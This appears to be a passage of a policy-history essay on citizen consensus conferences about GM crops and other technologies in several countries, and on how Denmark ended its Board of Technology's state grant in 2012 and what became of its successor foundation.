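France had led the effort to get a GM maize approved in the European Union, but in February 1997 it banned French farmers from growing it. A new left-green government lifted the ban in November and, in the same press release, promised a public debate on the Danish model. Environmental groups complained that the debate was coming after the decision. The government also needed a reason to delay other approvals without provoking a trade dispute with the United States, so it wanted the conference finished by July. This gave OPECST six months to organise it, about half the time the Board considered necessary. The conference took place during the football World Cup, and France's victory in the tournament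 made it harder for the panel to get newspaper coverage.

Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament in charge, was already conducting his own inquiry into GM crops. His steering committee had seven academics and no representatives of interest groups. It hired a marketing agency to recruit the 15 citizens because it feared pressure groups would plant "submarines" among people who answered an advertisement. Le Déaut at first planned to keep the committee's membership secret. Several environmental groups concluded that the organisers were deliberately excluding them, and refused to take part.

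The citizens were more independent than either side had expected. They interrupted the experts and sent them back to points they had avoided. After questioning 27 of them, the panel spent 20 hours writing its report and presented it on 22 June. It did not reject GM crops, but it asked for:

- reliable labelling, with GM and other crops kept apart throughout the food chain
- a law on who would be liable for harm discovered later
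- more public research on ecological risks
- representatives of society inside the expert committee that assessed GM crops
- an end to the use of antibiotic-resistance genes in making GM plants.

Some members also wanted a moratorium until the government had met these conditions.

Le Déaut's report appeared eight days later, after hearings with more than 200 people. He supported most of what the panel wanted and explained where he disagreed. He would have allowed some of the antibiotic-resistance genes case by case, and he wanted any citizens' commission to be separate from the experts. The government announced its policy on 30 July. It authorised two more types of GM maize and suspended approvals for two years for plants that can cross with wild relatives, such as oilseed rape. It rejected the panel's request on antibiotic-resistance genes and never replied directly to the panel's report.

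This was largely the policy the government had announced in November. Civil servants told Marris and Joly that the panel had backed them up, and the two researchers think the panel gave the policy legitimacy when some in government did not accept it. France then defended the policy in Europe, and in 1999 it and other countries called for a halt to new approvals. It also paid for research into effects that regulators had considered irrelevant, such as changes in farming practices. But by late 1999 the expert committee still had no significant public participation, and the system for tracing GM food had not gone beyond feasibility studies.

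OPECST's members, as elected politicians, believed that only they could legitimately advise the government, and they kept repeating that 15 citizens did not represent France. Le Déaut therefore decided which of the panel's conclusions to recommend to parliament. Politicians are entitled to disagree with a lay panel, but an office that considers itself the rightful source of advice is poorly suited to commissioning it from one.

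### Britain, 1994 to 2003

Britain held its first consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in November 1994. The sponsor, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, had an interest in the subject because it funds much of the country's research in the field. It commissioned the Science Museum in London to run the conference. The Independent reported that about 400 people answered advertisements and that the organisers chose 16 of them at random. According to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*, the panel included a road sweeper and an airline pilot.

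It was much less clear who would use the panel's advice. Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994) said that the organisers hoped the report would influence policy-makers, but it did not name any. The director of parliament's science and technology office sat on the steering committee, but his office had no official role.

Campaigners publicly accused the organisers of belonging to the biotechnology lobby and manipulating the panel. The citizens responded by sending everyone connected with the steering committee, including their own facilitator, out of the room while they wrote their report. They gave the technology qualified support and asked for stricter regulation and clear labelling. The conference cost £86,000, took 18 months to prepare and had a full-time press officer. It led to 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts, far more coverage than the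 Boston panel received. By the end of the decade, Britain had a fierce public controversy over GM crops. Sixteen people could hardly have prevented it, but the government might have been better prepared if a ministry had been responsible for responding to the panel.

The second British conference, in May 1999, was about radioactive waste. Two years earlier, the government had refused permission for an underground laboratory in Cumbria, a step towards a permanent waste store, and it had no clear alternative plan. The panel accepted underground storage if people could monitor and retrieve the waste. A House of Lords committee had recommended something similar two months before, so it is hard to credit the panel with what the government did next.

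In 2003 the government tried a much larger exercise on GM crops, called "GM Nation?". More than 20,000 people attended hundreds of open meetings. Because activists might dominate these, the organisers also held ten small discussion groups that each met for two full days. Participants in both favoured caution, and their concerns grew as they learned more. The government replied that it would continue to assess each crop separately, and promised measures on labelling and on keeping GM crops apart from others. Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, count this as a partial success because the government had wanted to move in favour of GM crops and failed to. That is a generous standard, since the government was already assessing crops case by case.

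### Does the political system explain the differences?

Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compare conferences on GM food in three countries and argue that the same procedure serves a different purpose in each political system. Denmark is "actively inclusive", meaning that the state helps groups take part in making policy, and it uses lay panels in an "integrative" way, as one contribution among others. France is "exclusive" and keeps such groups at a distance, so its officials use panels in a "managerial" way, to get a problem under control. The United States is "passively inclusive", meaning that anyone may lobby but the state does not help them organise, and whoever sets up a panel uses it for "advocacy".

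The French case fits the argument well but cannot test it, because it was one of the cases from which the argument was developed. The Boston panel is a fairer test, because the American case used to develop the argument was a different conference. The argument does reasonably well here, since private groups organised the Boston panel and the state took little notice. But "advocacy" only half describes the panel, because the organisers mainly wanted to promote citizen panels and had no agreed position on telecommunications.

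*Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics* examines lay panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland, and reports that a confident view of technology was more common among governing elites than on the panels. If citizens in such different countries reach similar conclusions, differences in what happens afterwards probably depend more on the governments than on the panels.

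Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing agri-biotechnology?*, sees less difference between the countries. He thinks that state-sponsored exercises, including the Danish ones, have made governments more answerable for how they regulate GM crops but have never let citizens challenge the decision to develop them. He accepts that Denmark went further than others. From 1987 to 1990 the Board and the adult-education associations supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology, and environmental groups received public money to take part in the debate. But he also reports that the Folketing followed a panel's recommendation when it excluded animals from a research programme. That decision was small, but it concerned which technology to develop, so it counts against his claim that citizens have no say in such matters.

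In Switzerland, which holds frequent referendums, a panel's idea can become law without the government's support. The Swiss technology assessment centre held its first "PubliForum", the Swiss version of the consensus conference, in May 1998. The organisers chose electricity as the topic because they considered GM crops too sensitive. Mirenowicz judged it a success in *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*. A PubliForum on GM food followed in 1999 and probably gave the Swiss farmers' organisation its idea of a partial moratorium. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops. Many other people had campaigned for a ban, so the panel deserves only a small part of the credit.

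The main weakness of Dryzek and Tucker's argument is that the three countries differed in more than their political systems. Their panels also had different sponsors and took place at different stages of the GM controversy. The political system does partly determine who sponsors a panel, as Dryzek and Tucker could reply, but American public bodies have sometimes used citizens' advice much as Danish ones did.

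### What difference does a client make?

The best American example comes from Texas, where state rules required electricity companies to consult the public about their plans. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies did so through deliberative polls. In each poll, a random sample of a few hundred people heard experts, discussed the subject in small groups and answered a questionnaire before and after. Support for saving energy rose sharply, and customers were willing to pay more for renewable power. The companies began to include both in the plans they submitted to the state regulator. In 1999 the Texas legislature required electricity sellers to get about 3 per cent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009.

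James Fishkin, who invented the method, gives the polls much of the credit. More cautious observers quoted by Goodin and Dryzek say the polls confirmed what supporters of renewable energy had long argued but could not prove. Either way, the outcome differed from Boston's, although the two exercises took place in the same political system within a year or two of each other. The Texas companies had to make a decision, and the law required them to consult the public.

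Some governments have gone further and promised in advance how they would respond to a panel's recommendations. In 2004, British Columbia, in Canada, brought together 160 randomly selected citizens and promised a referendum on any new voting system they recommended. Their proposal went to a referendum and fell just short of the majority it needed. In the Australian state of New South Wales, by contrast, the government paid for a citizens' jury on deposits for drinks containers, but the state premier had reportedly already promised the drinks industry that there would be no new law, whatever the jury recommended.

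| Panel | Who was supposed to listen | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, plant biotechnology, 1994 | Policy-makers in general | Wide press coverage, no clear effect on policy |
| Texas, electricity, 1996–98 | Companies and the state regulator | New company plans, then a renewable energy target |
| Boston, telecommunications, 1997 | Nobody in particular | No effect on policy |
| France, GM food, 1998 | Parliament, through its own office | A reply from the office's rapporteur, while the government largely kept its existing policy |
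| British Columbia, voting system, 2004 | Voters, through a promised referendum | Defeat at the referendum |

A parliamentary client seems to ensure that somebody reads the report. Le Déaut attached the French panel's conclusions to his own and explained where he disagreed, while the Boston statement went no further than the offices that received it. But a client need not be a parliament, as Texas shows, and even with a parliamentary client, the French panel achieved little that the government had not already decided to do. It probably matters more whether the client still has a decision to make.

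These cases cannot show how much difference a client makes. There are only a few, they cover different subjects, and governments may give a panel a proper role mainly when they expect to like its answer. Marris and Joly add that most studies of consensus conferences came from people closely involved in running or promoting them. A better study would compare several panels on similar questions in one country, some with a client and some without, but nobody has arranged one.

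A panel can also affect people who never asked for its advice. At Australia's first consensus conference, on GM food in March 1999, the representative of Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seeds, treated the event as a chance to reassure the public, and the citizens reacted with hostility. When they delivered their report, he gave up his reserved seat on the floor and watched from the balcony. According to Goodin and Dryzek, the company changed its communications strategy and began to take public scepticism more seriously.

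### World Wide Views

The Board's World Wide Views project was the most ambitious attempt to take citizen panels abroad. The Board coordinated partner organisations around the world, which put the same questions to citizens in their own countries on a single day, shortly before a major UN conference.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Citizens | UN conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2009 | Climate change | 38 | About 4,000 | Copenhagen, December 2009 |
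| 15 September 2012 | Biodiversity | 25 | About 3,000 | Hyderabad, October 2012 |
| 6 June 2015 | Climate and energy | 76 | About 10,000 | Paris, December 2015 |

Local organisers chose about 100 citizens for each meeting to reflect the variety of their country or region. The citizens read the same booklet beforehand, watched the same short films and discussed the subject at small tables with a moderator. They then voted individually on multiple-choice questions, and the organisers put the results online so that anyone could compare countries.

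Unlike in a consensus conference, the citizens did not write the questions, choose the experts or have to agree. Comparing Denmark with Bangladesh required standard questions, but these limited participants to answers somebody else had thought of. In 2009 the organisers partly made up for this with a final session in which each table wrote its own recommendation. The worldwide totals also need careful interpretation, because a hundred people are a small sample of any country, and a meeting in a country of five million counted for as much as one in a country of a billion.

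About nine in ten participants in 2009 thought an agreement in Copenhagen was urgent, and a similar share wanted to keep global warming to 2°C or less. The conference ended without a binding treaty. The accord that some governments negotiated there mentioned 2°C, but leaders of the largest industrial countries had already recognised that limit in July, before the citizens voted.

By 2015 the project had much better access. The UN's climate secretariat and the French public debate commission helped launch it, and France hosted the negotiations. Most participants wanted countries to update their climate commitments every five years, and the Paris Agreement contains a five-year cycle, but this option was already in governments' February negotiating text, four months before the citizens met. The organisers could present the results to delegates, and some delegates may have found them encouraging.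 Nobody seems to have traced a clause of either climate text to the votes.

Citizens' advice can't easily influence UN negotiations, because nearly 200 governments have to agree and delegates take their instructions from home. Most of those countries held no World Wide Views meeting, so their delegations heard nothing from their own citizens. Where a meeting did take place, the government did not have to explain why its negotiating position differed from what the citizens had recommended.

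## Why did Denmark end the Board's state funding in 2012?

In November 2011 every party in the Folketing agreed to end the Board's state funding because they wanted the money for research. At the time, the Board was preparing the second World Wide Views, on biodiversity, and leading a European project to set up technology assessment for parliaments in other countries.

In November 2011 the parties made a budget agreement, and the research ministry drafted a bill to abolish the Board. The minister introduced the bill in February 2012, and the public Board existed until June. Accounts of the closure often state mistakenly that a law abolished the Board in November 2011. The mistake is understandable, since the ministry laid out its draft like a finished bill and left only the date of introduction blank. The order of events matters because some of the minister's reasons for the closure appeared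 only after the parties had decided on it.

### The agreement of 15 November

An election in September had brought to power a coalition of the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party. All three parties had supported the Board in the 1980s. The new research minister, Morten Østergaard, was a Social Liberal, like Lone Dybkjær, who had first proposed the Board.

The Danish budget sets aside a "research reserve", which the parties then divide among research programmes. The reserve for 2012 was 686 million kroner. On 15 November the parties agreed to raise it by 300 million to keep public spending on research and development at or above 1 per cent of GDP. *Aftaler om Finansloven for 2012* (Regeringen, 2011), the government's collection of budget agreements, contains the text and an annex on where the extra money would come from.

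| Source of the money | Million kroner |
|---|---|
| Cheaper purchasing across the state | 100 |
| Smaller funds for employment schemes | 96 |
| Dropping a full-time activity requirement for some long-term unemployed people | 39 |
| Ending grants for analyses and initiatives in education | 25 |
| Simpler rules for pricing home help | 20 |
| Lower prices for childhood vaccines | 13 |
| Ending the Board's grant | 6 |
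| Total | 299 |

The annex covered the Board in three short sentences. The parties proposed ending its grant, which they put at 10 million kroner a year, and estimated that closing the Board would save 6 million in 2012. They did not comment on its work or explain why they had chosen it. They said more about the vaccines, citing an analysis that found Denmark paid two to three times as much as Sweden and Norway for two of them.

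The next day, Klüver and the Board's chair and deputy chair called the decision "shocking" in a letter to the Board's council of representatives, *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet* (Klüver, 2011). They passed on a rumour that somebody had told the negotiators the Board would survive, losing only its core grant, and that the Folketing would set aside money to buy services from it. They were not sure whether to believe this, and the ministry had just told them to expect a bill to close the Board the following Monday.

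The published texts give the rumour little support. Both the annex and the ministry's press release from the same afternoon, Uddannelsesministeriet's *Bred aftale om fordeling af forskningsmilliard* (2011), refer to closing the Board. Still, the politicians may not have thought hard about the closure, which was the smallest of seven savings they agreed to. The press release lists Mette Bock as the contact for Liberal Alliance, a small free-market party. Two days after the deal, she asked the minister where he intended to place the Board's tasks, according to the Folketing's list of letters and questions on the closure, *Oversigt over henvendelser til Folketinget* (2012). Her party had evidently agreed to the closure without knowing what would happen to those tasks.

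### How much did the closure save?

Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser explained in the bill that the state had set aside 4.5 million kroner in the 2012 budget to wind the Board up, instead of the usual 10.5 million, and so expected to save up to 6 million that year and about 10 million in each later year. The 2012 saving was 2 per cent of the 300 million the parties were looking for. Without that saving, the research reserve would have been 980 million kroner instead of 986 million.

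Even the Board's full grant was small compared with other sums in the same agreement. The parties set aside 1.5 per cent of the reserve, nearly 15 million kroner, for administering the research programmes. That was over 4 million more than the Board had received in a year. They also allocated an extra 10 million kroner to a group of approved institutes that provide technical services to companies, for work on energy-saving buildings.

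The agreement distributed money for 2012 only, so most of what the state would eventually save by permanently closing the Board did not help fill the gap the negotiators faced in November. They counted only one year of savings from the Board towards the total, although they had counted four years for the education grants.

The saving for 2012 then shrank. In March the ministry asked the Folketing's finance committee for permission to move up to 3 million kroner from a fund for research infrastructure into a private foundation that would take over the Board's work (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Aktstykke nr. 65*, 2012). If the foundation needed the whole amount, closing the Board would add only 3 million kroner to research that year, or 1 per cent of the 300 million. Østergaard (2012) told the research committee that shutting everything down would have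 cost about 1 million kroner more than continuing as a foundation. He did not explain the difference, but the Board had staff who would need notice and premises it would have to leave.

### The consultation and the protests

The ministry consulted on its draft bill from 23 November to 2 January. It received 106 replies on time, 98 of them with substantive comments, and five more late. Most opposed the bill. The ministry's summary of the replies, *Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012), mentions only one in favour. It came from CO-industri, which represents unions in manufacturing and welcomed securing the research reserve by closing the Board.

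Most of the replies disputed the economics, arguing that the Board brought EU money to Denmark, got experts to work for free, and was worth more to the country than it cost. Many complained that the Folketing was about to decide without evidence and should pay for an international evaluation first. About half praised the Board's contribution to democracy through its citizen hearings and consensus conferences.

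The replies do not measure Danish opinion, partly because the Board helped to organise them. On 2 December its director emailed the governors and the council to point out that anybody could reply, including foreigners. The email, *Høring om Teknologirådets nedlæggelse og artikel i Nature* (Klüver 2011), also offered three arguments as inspiration: Denmark needed the Board, an evaluation should come before a decision, and the closure made no economic sense. All three appear repeatedly in the ministry's summary. There was nothing improper about this, but it means that the number of replies partly reflects how many contacts the Board had.

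Judging by the names in Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Oversigt over høringssvarene fordelt på hovedkategorier*, close to half of the 111 respondents were outside Denmark. They included John Dryzek and Edna Einsiedel, who had both studied lay panels; a former chairman of the US House science committee; and a professor in Taiwan with 154 co-signatories. The Danish employers' confederation, which nominated one of the Board's governors, preferred not to comment. The adult-education associations, which also nominated a governor, began their reply, Dansk Folkeoplysnings Samråd's *Udkast til lovforslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), by saying how surprised they were at the news.

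The Board's sister offices had protested within days. On 18 November the leaders of offices in eight countries, along with Flanders and Catalonia, sent the Folketing an open letter warning that Denmark might cut itself off from parliamentary technology assessment just as the field was spreading beyond Europe. EPTA (2011) also pointed out that the Board was leading a 5.4 million euro project, financed by the European Commission, to establish such offices in southern and eastern Europe. Burchardt (2011), who chaired the German parliament's research committee and held EPTA's presidency that year, wrote a second letter, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*. Much of it repeats EPTA's letter word for word, so it should not count as an independent opinion.

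The journal *Nature* called the plan "ill-conceived" in an editorial at the end of November, according to extracts in the Folketing's *Oversigt over henvendelser til Folketinget*. The editors wanted to save the Board but described budget cuts as unavoidable. They suggested that the Board take on more externally funded projects and work for decision-makers at every level instead of mainly for parliament. The environmental group NOAH found it doubly ironic that politicians were closing a body meant to involve citizens without involving anyone in the decision.

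All this showed that specialists abroad, including in Taiwan, regarded the Board highly, but their opinion was unlikely to worry a Danish party because they could not vote in Danish elections.

### The Board's case and the minister's answers

The Danish Board of Technology first tried to survive the loss of its grant by arguing, in its reply to the consultation, that the agreement concerned only the grant. The Folketing could therefore leave the Board's Act in force, let the Board operate through 2012 on the 4.5 million kroner meant for winding it up, and find it a new grant for 2013. The Board had enough outside projects to keep its staff busy if it postponed its own.

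This was a strained reading of the agreement, since the estimate of 6 million was based on the Board closing. The arithmetic was sound, though, because the proposal would have left the 6 million in the research reserve and the parties had not yet spent any of the savings from later years.

Østergaard refused any new fixed grant. He argued that the Board was closed because the research reserve needed to increase, and that a grant to its successor would conflict with that need. This argument is less convincing for 2013 than for 2012, because the agreement had raised the reserve for only one year, though he may have expected to need the money again.

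The Board also argued that closing it would lose Denmark money. It had signed EU contracts worth 13 million kroner in 2011, more than its grant, and 70 per cent of its applications for EU funds succeeded. The comparison with the grant overstates the Board's case, because contracts signed in one year often pay for work over several, and the money has to cover the cost of that work. Østergaard replied that EU income alone could not keep the Board running, partly because the EU usually expects recipients to pay a share of a project's costs.

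He was probably right about that. But he also argued that private bodies could take over the Board's activities and obtain EU money "in a similar way". If the Board could not survive on EU projects because it had to contribute its own money, a successor without a grant would find it even harder.

#### The evaluation

The Board requested an international evaluation in 2010 and 2011, before anyone had publicly proposed closing it. After the closure was proposed, the Board offered to spend 2012 being evaluated, and many of the consultation replies asked for the same thing.

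Østergaard answered that an evaluation would not produce any more money for research and could not change how the parties had divided the reserve. He was right about the money, but the parties were unwilling, not unable, to change the division. They could have changed it if evaluators had found that the Board saved the state far more than it cost. Setting priorities means comparing what different uses of the money are worth, and nobody had assessed what the Board was worth.

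His answer did fit what he had repeatedly told the committee, that he had no complaint about the Board. In a written answer from March, *Svar på L 79* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012), he explained that the parties had unfortunately had to set very hard priorities, and that the closure did not imply criticism of how the Board did its job. If the quality of the Board's work had played no part in the decision, a report on that quality could not affect the decision. This position also spared him from defending a judgement of the Board that he had no evidence for.

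#### Who would choose the topics?

The Board ended its reply by asking the Folketing to concentrate on whether the Board should remain able to start advisory work on its own initiative. Without the core grant, any funder who disliked a subject could stop the work by declining to pay for it.

Østergaard thought paying customers could decide instead. In *Svar på L 79* (Østergaard, 2012), he told the committee on 2 March that the Folketing or the parties could order work from the new foundation under the normal rules for public purchasing. He rejected the Board's suggestion that the state create a special programme or fund for assessments of this kind. Under his arrangement, the Folketing might well get useful hearings, but only on subjects it had already thought of.

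### From the bill to the foundation

At the start of January 2012, the Board complained that it saw no sign of anyone working to continue its activities, but by the middle of the month it had proposed a foundation itself. Østergaard introduced the bill, L 79, on 1 February.

At the first reading on 9 February, there was wide support for letting the Board's work continue in private hands. Østergaard supported this provided that the foundation competed for work on ordinary market terms. He would not give it the special status of the approved technical institutes, but he left the Folketing free to make an agreement with it.

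The Board's accounts made this look risky. Working with an accountant, its managers forecast that the foundation would lose about 1 million kroner in 2012 and 2 million in 2013 before making 1.2 million in 2014, and they planned to cut staff. The accountant would not sign the necessary valuation unless someone covered the first two years' losses, because he did not expect the foundation to survive them otherwise. The ministry therefore had to ask for the 3 million kroner.

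On 17 April the research committee recommended the bill unchanged, and no party recorded disagreement. The committee praised the Board's independence, impartiality and new thinking, and was pleased that it would continue as a foundation. Udvalget for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012) also records that the committee looked forward to working with the foundation, so long as this did not oblige the Folketing to commit particular resources. Bertel Haarder, the Board's critic from 1988, was a member of the committee.

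The Folketing then passed the bill as *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, which repealed the 1995 Act and took effect the day after its publication. The ministry took over the Board's assets and liabilities so that it could transfer them to the foundation. EPTA dates the foundation's creation to 20 June 2012, just over seven months after the budget agreement.

### Why this grant?

The documents show that the parties wanted more money for research and took 6 million kroner of it from the Board. They do not show who proposed cutting the Board's funding or whether anyone in the negotiations defended it. Any explanation of why the parties chose the Board is therefore partly inference.

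Østergaard's explanation, that the decision was about budget priorities, has the best support. It appears in the agreement, and he never departed from it. But it explains why the parties wanted savings better than why they chose to cut the Board's funding. A government that could save 100 million kroner by buying computers and cleaning more cheaply could probably have found another 6 million elsewhere. Ministers also have a reason to prefer this kind of explanation, since it is unlikely to offend anyone.

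Belief in the market is a weaker explanation. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Østergaard, 2012), his written introduction to the bill, the minister wrote that the bill was meant to open up the Board's field as well as save money. Neither the agreement nor the ministry's draft of 21 November mentions this second purpose. It first appears in the papers of 1 February, after the consultation, so it looks more like a justification the ministry added later than a motive for the original decision. (If the rumour about buying services from the Board is true, something similar came up during the negotiations.) The argument was also odd, because the 1995 Act had never given the Board a monopoly and anyone in Denmark could already carry out technology assessment. Closing the Board removed a subsidised competitor but did not create demand, and the accountant's doubts suggest there were few potential customers.

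The coalition that closed the Board, within two months of taking office, was made up of the Board's old supporters. Other politicians had disliked the Board since the 1980s. The Progress Party tried to abolish it in 1988, and it suffered a large cut in 2001, but Venstre and the Conservatives then governed for ten years without closing it. One of the parties on the right may have asked for the closure during the negotiations, and the published papers would not show it. But the coalition still had to agree, and nothing suggests that it resisted.

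The Board was also not very well known. Its governors and council reviewed its work in 2011 and concluded that it needed to be more visible and work more with the press. Maja Horst, who studied the Danish ideal of consensus with Alan Irwin, argues in *On the weakness of strong ties* (2014) that the lack of active support from the Danish public may have been an unintended result of the Board's success in becoming an established institution. One possible explanation is that a body with a permanent Act and a yearly grant may have no need to recruit supporters, and people who assume it will always exist may have no reason to organize in its support.

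Horst had some connection with the Board, since she received its director's email and replied to the consultation, but her argument is hardly flattering to it. The weakness of the argument is that very few public bodies of this size have a popular following, yet most such bodies do not close. The Board's low visibility made it safe to end the grant, but does not explain why anyone wanted to end it.

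Weak attachment among members of parliament probably explains more. The Folketing had cut its formal ties with the Board in 1995, when it abolished the committee that oversaw the Board. In 2012 its members praised the Board and hoped to keep using it, but declined to fund it. The many hearings they requested seem to count against this explanation, but those requests came from members of specialist committees, while the people who settle a budget agreement weigh many more claims for money. A committee that had found a hearing on energy policy useful had no particular reason to defend the core grant unless it realised that the grant paid the organisers' salaries.

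The most likely explanation combines this with the search for money. The negotiators needed 300 million kroner quickly, the Board was a small item with no supporters who could punish them politically, and none of the eight parties cared enough to take it off the list. The protests came after the parties had announced a deal, when giving back 6 million kroner would have meant reopening the deal with all eight. Notes from the negotiations or frank interviews with participants could confirm this, or show that one party had insisted on the closure.

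## What happened to the Board after 2012, and why have similar offices survived or closed?

The private foundation that took over the Board's work in June 2012 kept its director and most of its staff but had no fixed public grant. In early 2013 it expected a yearly turnover of about 9 million kroner, according to EPTA. That was less than half of the Board's combined income from its grant and outside projects.

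### A friendly parliament with no money

In September 2012 the Folketing's research committee gave the foundation a temporary link to parliament (Folketinget, *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet*, 2012). Two members of the Folketing would sit on the foundation's council of representatives until the end of 2013. A committee that wanted the foundation's help with a hearing or a study could apply to the Folketing for the money.

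The two members, Jens Henrik Thulesen Dahl of the Danish People's Party and Per Clausen of the Red-Green Alliance, otherwise agreed on little, but their joint note, an annex to Folketinget's *Beretning om Fonden Teknologirådet* (2014), concluded that the arrangement had not worked. The Folketing had no fund that committees could apply to. The committees' own budgets, for travel and similar expenses, were too small to pay for a study, and the administration had no procedure for ordering one. The foundation had learned this early from a committee chair and several committee secretaries, and had looked for other customers to survive.

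Members of the Folketing from across the political spectrum wrote letters supporting the foundation's applications to charities. A politician gives up nothing by writing such a letter, so the letters are weak evidence of how much the Folketing wanted the work.

By then the foundation had 16 permanent staff and activity worth 9.5 million kroner a year, and it needed about 12 million to break even. Most of its income came from EU projects. Some came from municipalities and regions that wanted help involving citizens, and some from charities, though the foundation had found only one or two Danish charities whose aims fitted forward-looking analysis for politicians. It admitted that its projects did not attract much attention from the Folketing, because they responded to EU research calls and the charities' priorities. The two members listed subjects the foundation might take up if somebody paid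 for the work, including synthetic biology, the future use of Danish land and strategies against international surveillance.

They preferred a rolling three-year agreement between the Folketing, the government and the foundation, under which ministries would pay for agreed results. They rejected a direct service contract because they thought a parliament should not have that kind of standing agreement with a private foundation. They also considered the German practice of putting the work out to tender every few years, but only one Danish bidder could realistically have won.

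The committee attached the note to its own report and said it wanted to promote "possible" cooperation with ministries, without obliging the government to take part. A draft from the Folketing had also stressed that parliament was united in ending the fixed grant. The committee left this out of the final version, but the grant was not restored.

The foundation later lost its full membership in EPTA, the European network. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must serve a parliament and have its own budget and secretariat. EPTA let the foundation remain a full member in 2013 and 2014 while it sorted out its relationship with the Folketing. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the foundation has been an associate, with no vote in the network's council, since 2017.

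### Growth without a grant

The accountant who doubted in 2012 that the foundation would survive was too pessimistic. The table uses figures from companydata.dk, which draws on the foundation's annual reports. The 2013 staff number comes from the two members' note.

| Year | Revenue (million kroner) | Result (million kroner) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10.6 | −0.3 | 16 |
| 2015 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 25 |
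| 2017 | 12.6 | 0.2 | 17 |
| 2020 | 20.9 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 2022 | 28.6 | −0.4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 42.7 | 0.3 | 53 |
| 2025 | 33.7 | −0.6 | 41 |

In 2020, the foundation's revenue matched the old Board's, at just over 20 million kroner. In 2025, it was about 30 per cent higher than the Board's, after adjusting for the rise in Danish prices of roughly a quarter since 2011.

Part of the growth came from the foundation's purchase in 2023 of DeltagerDanmark ("ParticipationDenmark"), an organisation that Rune Baastrup had co-founded in 2016 and that worked with municipalities on climate and energy. Baastrup became director of the merged organisation, which took the name Democracy X in February 2024. Revenue has since fallen by a fifth. The foundation's equity dropped from 4.4 million kroner at the end of 2023 to less than 0.9 million two years later, an amount that one bad year could eliminate.

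The Board's clients have changed more than its size. The Danish Board of Technology's *Partners*, an undated list of dozens of names, includes the Folketing, EU institutions, Danish ministries, the regions, 12 municipalities, three waste companies and several charities. A client could buy an online citizens' meeting for 20,000 to 40,000 kroner, according to the Board's *Online citizen engagement*. More recently, Democracy X won a public tender for management consultancy.

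Technology is now one of several subjects the foundation works on. In 2013 it already expected to use its methods on problems in which technology mattered less. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DEMOCRACY X* (2024), a directory entry in the organisation's own words, lists its three long-term themes as planetary boundaries, technological acceleration and democratic empowerment. Democracy X still does technology assessment, and in 2026 it began asking citizens about an AI assistant for Danish public services, according to EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant*.

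Citizen panels have also survived, and some are much larger than the Board's were. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations*, the foundation designed and ran citizens' assemblies on the future of Europe for the European Commission, the Council and the Parliament. In Denmark it worked on a national citizens' assembly on climate policy. Klüver (2022) told the Folketing's climate committee in *Intro til Klimaborgertingets rapport* that the assembly had 99 citizens, 76 of whom stayed to the end. Statistics Denmark took age, sex and region into account when drawing the names, but people with higher incomes and more education were somewhat overrepresented. The citizens developed their own themes during the first weekend and later voted on their recommendations. A lay panel can therefore run without a core grant if a public body wants the panel and can pay for it.

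### What a core grant made possible

With a core grant, the Board could start work on a subject that nobody had commissioned. Its best-documented success with politicians, the project on Denmark's ageing population, began with a proposal from the Board. *Samarbejdende demokrati* (2014), a newspaper letter by Møller, Severinsen and Klüver, lists four projects in which members of the Folketing had served as a Future Panel, on ageing, the energy system, obesity and sustainable transport. All four began between 2000 and 2010. In the last two, the health and transport committees acted as the panel. The three signatories ran the foundation and were recommending the method to politicians, so they would surely have mentioned a newer example if they had one, although only two years had passed since the closure.

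A Future Panel needs a secretariat that can spend months finding experts and persuading politicians before anyone has promised to take part. A commissioned body can do this only if somebody pays in advance, which Danish committees could not do, although they were among those best placed to use the results.

The Board had also warned that funders could block subjects they disliked. An official in charge of a large computer system, for example, has little reason to order a study of why such systems go wrong. The foundation planned strict rules to keep projects independent of their funders. Good rules can stop a client from rewriting the conclusions, but a study still needs a client willing to pay for it.

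In principle, a body that lives on commissions could set aside its profits for topics of its own choosing. Democracy X has hardly had any. Adding up its results from 2013 to 2025 gives a total profit of about 116,000 kroner on revenue of 288 million. (It may have spent some surpluses on its own projects within the same year, which these figures would not show.)

The Board lost more than money. The foundation told the two members that experts and interest groups used to do a large amount of free work for the Board because they expected it to reach politicians. If so, the grant and the link to the Folketing together brought the Board much more than 10.5 million kroner's worth of labour. This is the foundation's own account, and nobody has put a figure on the free work, but it is plausible because a professor who would advise parliament for free might still charge a waste company.

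EPTA records a "remarkable decrease" in demand for parliamentary hearings over roughly the five years before March 2013, and attributes it to the growing division between left and right in Danish politics. Because the decline began while the Board still had its grant, the Board would probably have become somewhat more distant from the Folketing even if it had kept the grant.

### How Congress closed the OTA

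In November 1994, Republicans won control of both houses of the US Congress for the first time in forty years. They had promised smaller government and wanted to start with Congress itself. The OTA cost about $22 million a year, around 1 per cent of what Congress spent on the legislative branch, and closing it would show they were serious.

Republican leaders argued that the office duplicated the work of bodies such as the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies, and that its reports often came too late to affect a vote. Some also thought it favoured the Democrats, partly because it had published sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. The complaint about speed was partly justified, since a typical report took as long as a House member's term. The charge of bias is less convincing, because each party held half the seats on the governing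 board.

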